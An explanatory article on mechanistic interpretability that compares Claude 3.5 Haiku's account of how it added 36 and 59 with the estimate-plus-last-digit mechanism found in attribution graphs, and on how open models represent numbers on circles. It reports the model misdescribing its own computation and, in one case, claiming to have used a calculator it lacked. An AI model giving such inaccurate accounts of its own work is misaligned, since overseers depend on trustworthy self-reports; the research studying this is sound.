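# Language models' explanations of their own arithmetic compared with the mechanisms found inside them

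## What does a model say when asked how it added two numbers?

A large language model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on text and do not build in a procedure for arithmetic, yet the models can add small numbers without writing out any steps. They will also explain how they did it if a user asks, but the user cannot check that explanation from the text alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can examine the computation and compare it with the explanation.

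In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic with the mechanism they found inside it. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model, in October 2024. They asked the model to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, its reply began "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", and it gave the tens as 3+5+1=9.

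A model's self-report is what it says afterwards about how it reached an answer. Here the model gives the schoolbook account, saying that it added the ones, carried the one and then added the tens. Because the account is in the first person and the past tense, it appears to describe something that happened on one occasion, but nothing in the exchange shows whether it did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, raises two possibilities: the model might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might follow the longhand method. Either would produce 95. The researchers instead found two processes running in parallel, a rough estimate of the sum and an exact calculation of its last digit.

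Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the 95 in the same conversation that contains its explanation, and found the same kinds of internal components active as for the bare sum. They checked this because the model might have added differently in conversation, in which case its explanation could still have been right about the sum it did there.

The schoolbook method does give 95, but a model's report that it used this method can still be false. People can give false reports of this kind too. Suppose a shopper adds 36 and 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, getting 96, and subtracting 1. When asked how she did it, she describes the column method she learned at school. That method is correct, but she didn't use it. She isn't necessarily lying, since she may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer. Whether a model's report is false is likewise a separate question from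 why the model gave it.

### The schoolbook method and its three commitments

England's Department for Education sets out the method in *Maths guidance KS 1 and 2* (2020), its guidance for primary schools. Pupils line up units under units and tens under tens, then add the columns from right to left. When a column comes to 10 or more, they regroup, exchanging ten ones for one ten. Within each column, they rely on sums they know by heart.

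For 36+59, the units column holds 6 and 9, which make 15. The pupil writes 5 in the units place and carries one ten. The tens column holds 3 and 5, and with the carried 1 they make 9. If u₁ and u₂ stand for the units digits of the two numbers, and t₁ and t₂ for their tens digits, the whole procedure is:

- carry c = 1 if u₁ + u₂ is 10 or more, otherwise 0
- units digit of the answer = u₁ + u₂ − 10c
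- total of the tens column = t₁ + t₂ + c

The units column affects the tens column only through the carry, c, which is either 0 or 1. If 59 is changed to 53, the units add up to 9, so nothing is carried and the answer is 89 instead of 95. The tens digits being added are 3 and 5 in both sums, so the answers' tens digits differ only because of the carry.

Anyone who accepts the schoolbook account as a description of what the model did therefore accepts three commitments:

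- (a) Separate columns: the model handles the units digits and the tens digits as separate columns, adding 6 to 9 and 3 to 5.
- (b) Units first: the model works out the units column before the tens column.
- (c) A carry: the model forms an intermediate value that records whether the units came to 10 or more, and this value then fixes the tens digit, as 9 with the carry and 8 without it.

A method can have some of these features without the others. Someone who adds 30 and 50 to get 80, then 6 and 9 to get 15, and finally 80 and 15, keeps the columns separate but starts with the tens. Someone else might add 3 and 5, write a provisional 8, and correct it to 9 on noticing that the units overflow. That person uses separate columns and a carry, but not in the schoolbook order. The shopper who rounds to 60 need not do any of the three. The Department's guidance also warns that columns are not always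 the best choice, and suggests adding 120 and 130 as 12 tens and 13 tens. The schoolbook account could therefore be right about one part of the computation and wrong about another, so each of its claims needs a separate test.

### From the question to the answer

Claude and most other current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. In many models, a whole number of up to three digits is one token. Such a model receives 36 as a single symbol rather than a 3 followed by a 6, so any separation into tens and ones has to happen inside the network.

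At each token position the transformer maintains a long list of numbers, or vector, known as the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token at that position and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a standard layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

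- h′ = h + Attention(h)
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the residual stream as it leaves. Each step adds to the vector, so its value at any depth is the starting representation plus everything earlier components have added. A component in a late layer can read what a component in an early layer added.

The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel. For a given position, each head computes how much weight to give the other positions it has access to, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and adds the result back to the residual stream. For a prompt such as "36+59=", attention heads can bring information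 about both numbers to the final position, where the network predicts the next token. The MLP layers typically do the computation that turns a 6 and a 9 into a 5, the last digit of their sum.

A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. The layers always run in the same order, so commitment (b) has a definite meaning inside a network. If the model adds the units first, the units result should appear at an earlier layer than the tens digit, and the tens digit should depend on the units result.

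A model can spread a long calculation over many forward passes by writing down intermediate results, because every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to answer in one word, so it couldn't write down the 15 or the 1 to carry. If there was a carry, it existed only as activity in the layers that led to 95. Where a number is a single token, the model also outputs both digits of the answer at once, so their order on the page doesn't show which it found first. A model that wrote its answer digit by digit would have to produce the 9 before the 5, although the school method finds the 5 first.

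The model had already answered 95 when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had added the two numbers. It generated its explanation token by token, with a new forward pass for each one, and none of these was the pass that had produced 95. The later passes had access to everything needed for the schoolbook account: the two numbers, the answer, and whatever the model had learned from text about how people explain addition. A model that had looked up 95 in a memorised table could have written the same explanation as a model that had carried the one, so the wording is very weak evidence about the method.

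Later passes can still access earlier ones, though, because attention heads can read the internal activity at earlier positions as well as the identity of the token. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found signs that some models use this earlier activity. In one experiment, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's own reply and then asked about it. Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible conversation had not changed, so the difference must have come from the earlier internal state. The ability was unreliable, and recognising one planted concept is much simpler than describing a calculation with several parts. Still, the delay between answer and explanation does not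 by itself show that an explanation is wrong.

Lindsey also sets out conditions that a self-report must meet to count as introspection. The two most relevant here are that the description is accurate and that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model's description could be accurate by luck. If the model did carry the one, but would have recited the school method in any case, its self-report would be true but would not show that it had access to its own workings. Lindsey cites models' descriptions of their own calculations as an example of failing the accuracy condition, the more basic of the two. Judging accuracy requires evidence about a model's internal workings from a source other than the model's own words.

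### Reading a quantity and changing it

Some of that evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activity. To look for a carry, a researcher runs the model on many addition problems, records the residual stream at some layer and position, and fits a formula that predicts from the recorded vector whether the problem involves a carry. The formula is usually linear, meaning a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If it works on new problems, the information is present in the activity.

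Information can be present in a model's activity without affecting its output. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change part of the activity and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In one type, called patching, they replace that part with activity from the same model running on another prompt.

A probe can find a carry in a machine that has no carrying step. For example, a hypothetical machine could add only by looking up answers in a table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Given 36 and 59, it looks up the entry and prints 95. It also stores the last digit of each number and the last digit of the answer (here 6, 9 and 5) in three slots that no other part of the machine ever reads. A probe can calculate the carry from these slots by adding the first two, subtracting the third and dividing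 by ten. For 36 + 59 this gives (6 + 9 − 5) / 10 = 1, and for 36 + 53 it gives (6 + 3 − 9) / 10 = 0. The formula is right for every sum in the table, and because it is linear, even the simplest kind of probe could learn it.

If we overwrite the three slots with 1, 2 and 3, the values they would hold for 41+22, the probe's reading falls from 1 to 0. The machine still prints 95, because the printed answer comes from the table. In a machine that did carry, changing only the carry from 1 to 0 would have changed the answer from 95 to 85.

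The carry is especially easy to mistake in this way because it can be worked out from the last digits of the two numbers and of the answer. A probe can read the carry from any model that adds correctly and keeps those digits in a suitably readable form, whatever method the model uses. A successful carry probe is therefore weak evidence for commitment (c) unless an intervention backs it up.

Real networks show the same gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, patching the positions that cover the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. At the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials where a language model picked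 the wrong answer. In one of the harder conditions, a linear probe still recovered the right answer from the final layer's activity about 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Probes and interventions can both mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may detect a property that is only correlated with the one the researcher cares about, and that a sufficiently complex probe may compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the model. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. If an intervention removes some information and the output stays the same, the model may still have been using that information, because another route through the network can produce the same result. An intervention can also change more than the researcher intended. The unchanged 95 is decisive for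 the invented machine because every part of it is visible, but in a real model it would be good evidence rather than proof.

Barez and colleagues recommend checking a model's self-report by treating it as a prediction about interventions. If a model claims that some piece of information led to its answer, changing that information inside the model should change the answer to match. If the model adds the columns separately, as in the schoolbook account, replacing the 9 in 59 with an 8 inside the network should change the last digit of the answer but not the tens digit, since 6 and 8 still make more than 10. If it also uses a carry, removing only the carry should lower the answer by exactly ten.

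*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test of this kind. It represents two-digit addition as a causal model, a diagram of which quantities determine which, with the tens digits, the units digits and a carry as separate variables. The test then swaps internal activity between sums that differ in whether they carry, to see whether some part of the network plays the role of the carry in the diagram. The result depends on how the researcher pairs the sums. If the swapped activity also encodes the approximate size of the other sum, that alone may change the tens digit.

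## How did Claude 3.5 Haiku compute 36 + 59?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two processes that ran in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum as near 92. The other responded to the final 6 and the final 9 and favoured answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced both processes in *Circuit Tracing* using a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes a simplified stand-in for Claude, so its strength as evidence against Claude's explanation depends partly on how it was built.

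### How researchers build an attribution graph

It is hard to trace a calculation through the neurons of the MLP layers because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using units called features, which people can interpret more easily. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average only 235 are active at any one token.

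Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x is the residual stream and w is the feature's own list of weights, then:

- activity of a feature = w · x if this exceeds the feature's threshold, otherwise 0
- imitated output of an MLP layer = the sum, over all features in that layer and earlier ones, of the feature's activity times the vector it writes to that layer

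Training pushes the transcoder's outputs towards those of the real MLP layers and penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder, so the features miss about a fifth of what the MLP layers produce.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct for this. They run Claude on the prompt, record how much weight each attention head gives to each position, and hold these attention patterns fixed in the stand-in. At every layer and position, they also add an error node, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the imitated one. These corrections guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

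Fixing the attention patterns also makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate, because the effect is the first feature's activity multiplied by a constant. The receiving feature fires if the sum of these effects passes its threshold. As an invented example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 when one number ends in 6 and 4 when the other ends in 9. Neither is enough alone, but together they come to 7, so the feature fires.

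An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group features with similar roles by hand and name each group. The result is a hypothesis about Claude, which they test by changing the activity of the features in Claude itself.

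### What each feature responds to

The prompt for the main graph was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku can do the sum without the "calc:" prefix, but Ameisen and colleagues kept it so that they could compare Haiku with a small 18-layer research model that the prefix helps.

Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading passages of text in which it is active, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Two-digit addition allows a more exact method. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, all of which it answered correctly, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activity on a square grid called an operand plot, with a along one side and b along the other, where each cell shows how active the feature was on that sum. Within this range of problems, the plot completely describes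 the feature's behaviour.

Different kinds of feature make different shapes on the grid. A feature for "the second number is near 60" makes one broad stripe, because it doesn't depend on the first number. A feature for "the second number ends in 9" makes ten thin stripes, spaced ten apart. A feature for "the sum is near 92" makes a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same when one number rises and the other falls by the same amount. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" makes a set of parallel diagonals.

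A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a lattice of separate dots instead. It fires on 36+59 and 76+19, but not on 37+58, although all three sums equal 95. Ameisen and colleagues write this feature as _6+_9, where the underscore stands for any digits, and use a tilde for "approximately", as in ~92.

### From two numbers to 95

At the tokens 36 and 59, features represent each number's last digit, its rough size, and in some cases its exact value. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where the two routes run in parallel.

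The last-digit path begins with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate the _6+_9 feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The magnitude path uses features that respond to broad ranges of values. One responds to adding something near 57, a range that includes 59. It feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a low-precision branch of this path from a moderate-precision one, so the model has several estimates that differ in precision.

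The two paths meet in late features for sums ending in 95 and in the output, where their effects add together. Every candidate answer has a score, and each active feature raises the scores of the answers that fit it. Features on the last-digit path raise the scores of all numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105. Features on the magnitude path raise the scores of numbers near the estimate of 92, including 91, 92 and 93, which end in the wrong digit. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so it gets strong support from both paths.

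This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. An estimate of 92 or 98 is close enough to give 95, but an estimate of 89 is closer to 85.

The estimate must be precise enough to distinguish 95 from other numbers ending in 5. Rounding each number to the nearest ten gives 40+60=100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. Adding only the tens digits gives 30+50=80, which is closer to both 75 and 85 than to 95. The magnitude path therefore also needs some information about the units, which it gets by representing 36 and 59 as approximate quantities, "near 36" and "near 60", instead of splitting them into digits.

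The same fact explains how the model can get the tens digit right from the size of the whole numbers, without a carry. In the schoolbook method, 36+59=95 has a higher tens digit than 36+53=89 only because of the carry. In a method based on size, the estimate should be about 6 lower for the second sum, because 53 is 6 less than 59. If the estimate falls from 92 to 86, the nearest number ending in 9 is 89.

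Very few features in the graph represent the complete answer before the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the computation as several intermediate heuristics rather than a procedure that produces one confident result. They also relate their features to the work of other researchers, who used a different method and described numbers as positions on circles.

### Why the last digit needs a lookup

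Ameisen and colleagues prove that no single feature can detect all sums that end in 5 from inputs like "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" without intermediate features like _6+_9. The proof applies to the model's neurons as well as the transcoder's features, because both add up their inputs and then apply a threshold.

Take a feature that reads two numbers, and let F(x, y) be the total input it receives when the numbers are x and y. Each number makes its own contribution to the total, so F(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + c, where c is a constant. Now take two sums, x+y and z+w, and swap their second numbers to get x+w and z+y. The same four contributions appear before and after the swap, so:

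F(x, y) + F(z, w) = F(x, w) + F(z, y)

Suppose the feature fires on both x+y and z+w. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so their total is more than twice the threshold. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The feature must therefore fire on at least one of x+w and z+y. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

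A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to fire on 1+4 and 2+3. The constraint means it would also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. Likewise, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" that responded directly to 6+9 and 7+8 would also respond to 6+8 or 7+9, which make 14 and 16.

The model can solve the problem in two steps. It can have a separate feature for each pair of final digits, such as a 6 in the first number and a 9 in the second, and then connect all the pairs that give 5 to one "ends in 5" feature. A feature for a single pair is possible because swapping the second numbers of two sums that fit the pair gives another sum that fits it. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement when they examined the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on the prompt. The features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6+9, 7+8 and other such pairs.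 They call the pair features lookup-table features because each one works like an entry in a table of digit sums. Lindsey and colleagues compare them to the one-digit addition facts that many people have memorized.

The constraint does not explain why the graph lacks a carry. A feature could detect a carry in one step by adding the units digits and applying a threshold. If two pairs of digits each total at least 10 and we swap their second digits, at least one of the new pairs also totals at least 10. In this respect, detecting a carry is easier for a network of this kind than detecting that a sum ends in 5.

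### Suppressing parts of the computation

If the two paths are as separate as they appear in the graph, disturbing one should leave the other working. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in Claude one group of features at a time, setting each feature in the group to the negative of its normal value.

Suppressing the last-digit features on either number reduced activity all along the last-digit path: in _6+_9, in "ends in 5" and in the late features for sums ending in 95. The magnitude path stayed mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Suppressing the size features on either number weakened the estimate but left the last-digit path unchanged.

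The changes in Claude's answer were harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Claude confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added the remaining 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the particular digits. In both cases, though, suppressing the last-digit features changed the last digit and left the tens digit at 9.

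The tens digit staying at 9 counts somewhat against a carry, though neither test changed the carry alone. If suppression removed the 6 or the 9, a model that carried would have no 1 to carry, and its tens digit would drop to 8. But if suppression in effect replaces one digit with another, the new pair may still total more than 10, as 9+9 does, and the tens digit would stay at 9 even in a model that carried.

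Suppressing features later in the computation made the answer less precise. Pushing the _6+_9 features negative spread Claude's predictions over about 5 numbers, and pushing the late "ends in 95" features negative spread them over a wider range. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this wider range may come from the estimate near 92, which remained.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was nearly guaranteed. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during these tests too, so suppressing one feature almost has to weaken the features it feeds directly. The fall in _6+_9 after they suppressed "ends in 6" is therefore weak evidence for the graph. The effects several steps later and the effects on the answer could have contradicted the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on the answer as the most important check.

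The strength of the interventions is also a reason for caution. In many of their experiments, the researchers found that setting features to zero didn't change the output enough, so they used negative values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest still works when those features are set to zero.

### The self-report beside the graph

Claude's explanation makes a series of specific statements, and each can be checked against the traced paths.

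| Claude's explanation | What the attribution graph contains |
|---|---|
| It added the ones, 6+9=15 | A lookup feature for 6 and 9, leading to "the sum ends in 5" |
| It carried the 1 | No carry |
| It then added the tens, 3+5+1=9 | No such sum; features for the size of the whole numbers lead to "near 92" |
| The result was 95 | Late features for sums ending in 95, and the output 95 |
| No mention of an estimate | A magnitude path running alongside the last-digit path |

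The statement about the ones partly matches the mechanism. Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 separately from the rest of the calculation, but this path produces only the last digit, 5. The explanation gives the full total of 15, which includes the 10 that a pupil would carry.

The tens column has no such counterpart. Ameisen and colleagues found some features for numbers that begin with a particular digit, including one that promotes answers beginning with 9, but none of the traced steps adds the 3, the 5 and a carried 1 to get 9. The description of separate columns is therefore accurate only for the units digit.

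The implication that the model adds the units first is less well supported. The estimate near 92 changed little when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, so it doesn't depend on the last-digit path in the way a tens column depends on the units.

Any sum that activates the _6+_9 feature requires a carry, so a probe could read the carry from this feature. But for Claude to carry, something would have to pass that information to the tens digit. The connections that Ameisen and colleagues traced from _6+_9 lead to answers ending in 5.

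The model might compute a carry that the graph doesn't show. The carry could be in the part of the MLP output that the features don't reproduce, which appears in the graph only as error nodes that nobody can interpret. It could also work by changing the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given without explaining them. Or it could depend on a feature being switched off, such as one for "no carry needed", because the graph shows only active features. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

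In a different calculation, Claude said it had used a calculator, which it did not have, to find the cosine of a large number. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but here too they did not rule out one that their method had missed.

The stronger evidence against Claude's explanation is that it leaves out the estimate, which the graph does contain. The estimate matters because suppressing the size features weakened the features for the sum. Even if someone later found a carry in the error nodes, "I added the ones, carried the 1, then added the tens" would still omit one of the two routes by which Claude reached 95.

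Lindsey and colleagues also computed a graph for the conversation in which Claude explained its answer, and it contained the same features at each stage, from the inputs through the lookup table to the sum. Claude's explanation was therefore inaccurate for that conversation too. The graph traces the answer, 95, and not the words of the explanation, so it does not show where the explanation came from.

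### How far the result extends

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes that prove certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim that these mechanisms are typical. Addition may be an especially favourable case, because operand plots make its features unusually easy to check.

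The evidence for the mechanism goes well beyond one sum. The operand plots cover 10,000 problems, and the connections between features form a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Ameisen and colleagues also found similar families of features in their 18-layer model. Those features were less precise, which may be why that model got 98.6% of the sums right while Haiku got all of them right.

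The evidence about the explanation is much more limited, since it comes from asking one model one question about one sum. The exchange shows that Claude can misdescribe its arithmetic, but not how often it does so or whether a differently worded question would have led it to mention the estimate.

The comparison also depends on people having correctly identified what each feature does. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they had only passages of text to go on. For example, they mistook a _6+_9 feature for an "ends in 5" feature, because the passages that activated it tended to continue with a number ending in 5. That mistake would have hidden the lookup step, the part of the graph closest to Claude's own account. They found the error in the operand plots, where a _6+_9 feature appears as dots and an "ends in 5" feature appears as diagonals.

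Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, show that labels based on text can easily miss arithmetic altogether. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and wanted to automate the grouping and naming that researchers do by hand, which can take one or two hours per graph. They had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, briefly describe each feature based on five passages that activated it and the tokens it promoted or suppressed, then sort the descriptions into named groups.

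On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method worked well. It found a group for the unstated intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. Patel and colleagues then tried it on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers, which produced 1,885 groups. A language model acting as judge sorted the names of these groups:

| What the group's name described | Groups | Share |
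|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| A general tendency to output a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The groups did well on the usual measures. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance. A group can therefore be coherent and still reveal almost nothing about how the model adds. Patel and colleagues attribute this to labels that are too coarse, and do not conclude that Gemma lacks a mechanism. Their labelling method had no operand plots and ignored which features influenced which.

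The test also differs from the Haiku study in what the model had to produce. In the two examples that Patel and colleagues illustrate, they traced only the first digit of the answer, which is 5 for 114+405 (519) and 1 for 60+90 (150). A rough estimate of the sum is enough to determine either digit, so a last-digit path would have contributed little to the traced output even if Gemma has one.

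## How do open models represent numbers, and can they add by rotating them?

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so its own researchers had to trace how Claude adds. Other developers publish theirs, and several research groups have used these open models to study addition, starting with how a model represents a number. They found that the models represent numbers as points on circles, where a number's angle gives its last digit or its approximate size. A network could then add two numbers by adding their angles, much as turning a clock's hour hand five hours past ten brings it to three. At least one open model, GPT-J, appears to add this way, although nobody has isolated the step that combines the angles.

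### Numbers on circles

A dial has ten marks, 36° apart, numbered 0 to 9. Counting up from 0 moves the pointer one mark at a time, and after ten steps it is back at 0. The numbers 6, 16, 26 and 36 all put the pointer at 216°, so its angle gives only a number's last digit. A dial with 100 marks, 3.6° apart, gives each number from 0 to 99 its own angle, and puts 36 at 129.6°.

The number of marks is the dial's period, T. A network can store the angle for a number a as two coordinates, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). This pair is called a Fourier feature. A Fourier feature with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, and one with period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5.

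Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine four circles with a straight line:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list has nine entries. The first grows steadily with the number, and the other eight are its coordinates on the four circles. With only one circle, the list would trace a helix, because the position on the circle repeats while the first entry keeps growing. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-circle version a helix. They hypothesize that the residual stream at the token for a is approximately C × B(a), where C is a fixed matrix that gives each entry of B(a) its own direction. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so nine would be a compact summary of what it holds about a number.

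### The Clock algorithm

The idea that a network might add by rotation came from much smaller networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Clock time works like this, since five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. As *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts, the network saw only 30% of the possible pairs in training but eventually got the other 70% right, so it had not simply memorised its answers. Nanda and colleagues found that it placed the numbers on circles and combined them using two school formulas:

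- cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
- sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, the left-hand sides are the coordinates of their sum. The network can therefore find the sum's position by multiplying and adding coordinates it already has, without handling any digits. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm. It is also called the Fourier multiplication algorithm because the network adds numbers by multiplying their sines and cosines, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

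The network still has to turn a position into an answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies a relative of the algorithm for modular multiplication, gives the formula for this step. Adapted to ordinary sums, the score of a candidate answer c is:

score(c) = the sum, over all the circles, of A × cos(2π(a+b−c)/T)

Here A is the weight the network gives to each circle. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum. A wrong answer may match the sum's position on some circles, but its cosine is below 1 on the others, which lowers its score.

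### Adding 36 and 59 by angles

On the four circles in the helix, 36+59 looks like this:

| Period | Angle per unit | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

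The largest circle gives the whole answer for any sum below 100. Above that it also needs the straight line, because 19 and 119 share a position on the circle. The other three circles are still useful because they tolerate larger errors. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so an error of 2° is enough to turn 95 into 96. On the circle of period 10, the angle can be wrong by up to 18° and still be closest to the right digit.

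The scores show the same thing. The table below uses the formula with an equal weight of 1 for every circle, a simplification that makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

| Candidate | Score from the largest circle alone | Score from all four circles |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 0.992 | 1.49 |
| 90 | 0.951 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 0.809 | 3.81 |

On the largest circle alone, 94 scores almost as high as 95, so a little noise could put it ahead. The small circles clearly rule out 94 but not 85, which, like 95, is odd, is a multiple of 5 and ends in 5. Only the largest circle separates 85 from 95, and their scores there differ by about a hundred times as much as those of 94 and 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines two paths, one that finds the last digit and one that makes a rough estimate to select among numbers ending in that digit.

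If a model adds like this, its mistakes should often be off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

No step in this procedure carries a one. On the circle of period 10, 540° is one and a half turns. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a pupil would carry, but 540° and 180° are the same position, so the ten is lost. On the circle of period 100, the angles for 6 and 9 add up to 54°, the angle for 15, and the angles for 30 and 50 add up to 288°, the angle for 80. Together they make 342°. The extra ten contributes 36° like any other ten, so no separate step is needed to detect it and move it to another column.

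### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a language model used circles to add, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. They took GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.74% of new test problems correctly.

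Zhou and colleagues looked at which answers each layer's output favoured. For 15+93, most MLP layers favoured numbers near 108, while some components favoured every number with a particular remainder. One MLP layer favoured all the even numbers. These preferences form waves when plotted against the possible answers. Low-frequency waves rise over a broad range of numbers, so they indicate the sum's approximate size. High-frequency waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, indicate the sum's remainder when divided by the period.

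The researchers then filtered out one kind of wave at a time from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers:

| Filtered out | From attention and MLP layers | From attention only | From MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 5.9% correct | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| High frequencies | 27.1% correct | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The types of error are more informative than the accuracies. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing high frequencies from the attention layers instead led to errors of less than 6. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated the answer's size from its last digit by intervening on the model. Their model and method both differed from those in the Haiku study.

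The researchers traced the waves to the model's original training on text. When they trained the same architecture on addition alone, from random starting weights, the waves did not appear. That model reached 94.4% accuracy, and many of its errors were off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it the number vectors from a model already trained on text and kept them fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

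Zhou and colleagues could not look inside closed models, so they examined the models' mistakes. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's wrong answers to these sums were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. This fits the use of Fourier features, but it is weak evidence, because any method that finds the last digit separately from the answer's overall size would tend to make the same kind of error.

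### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training on addition: EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

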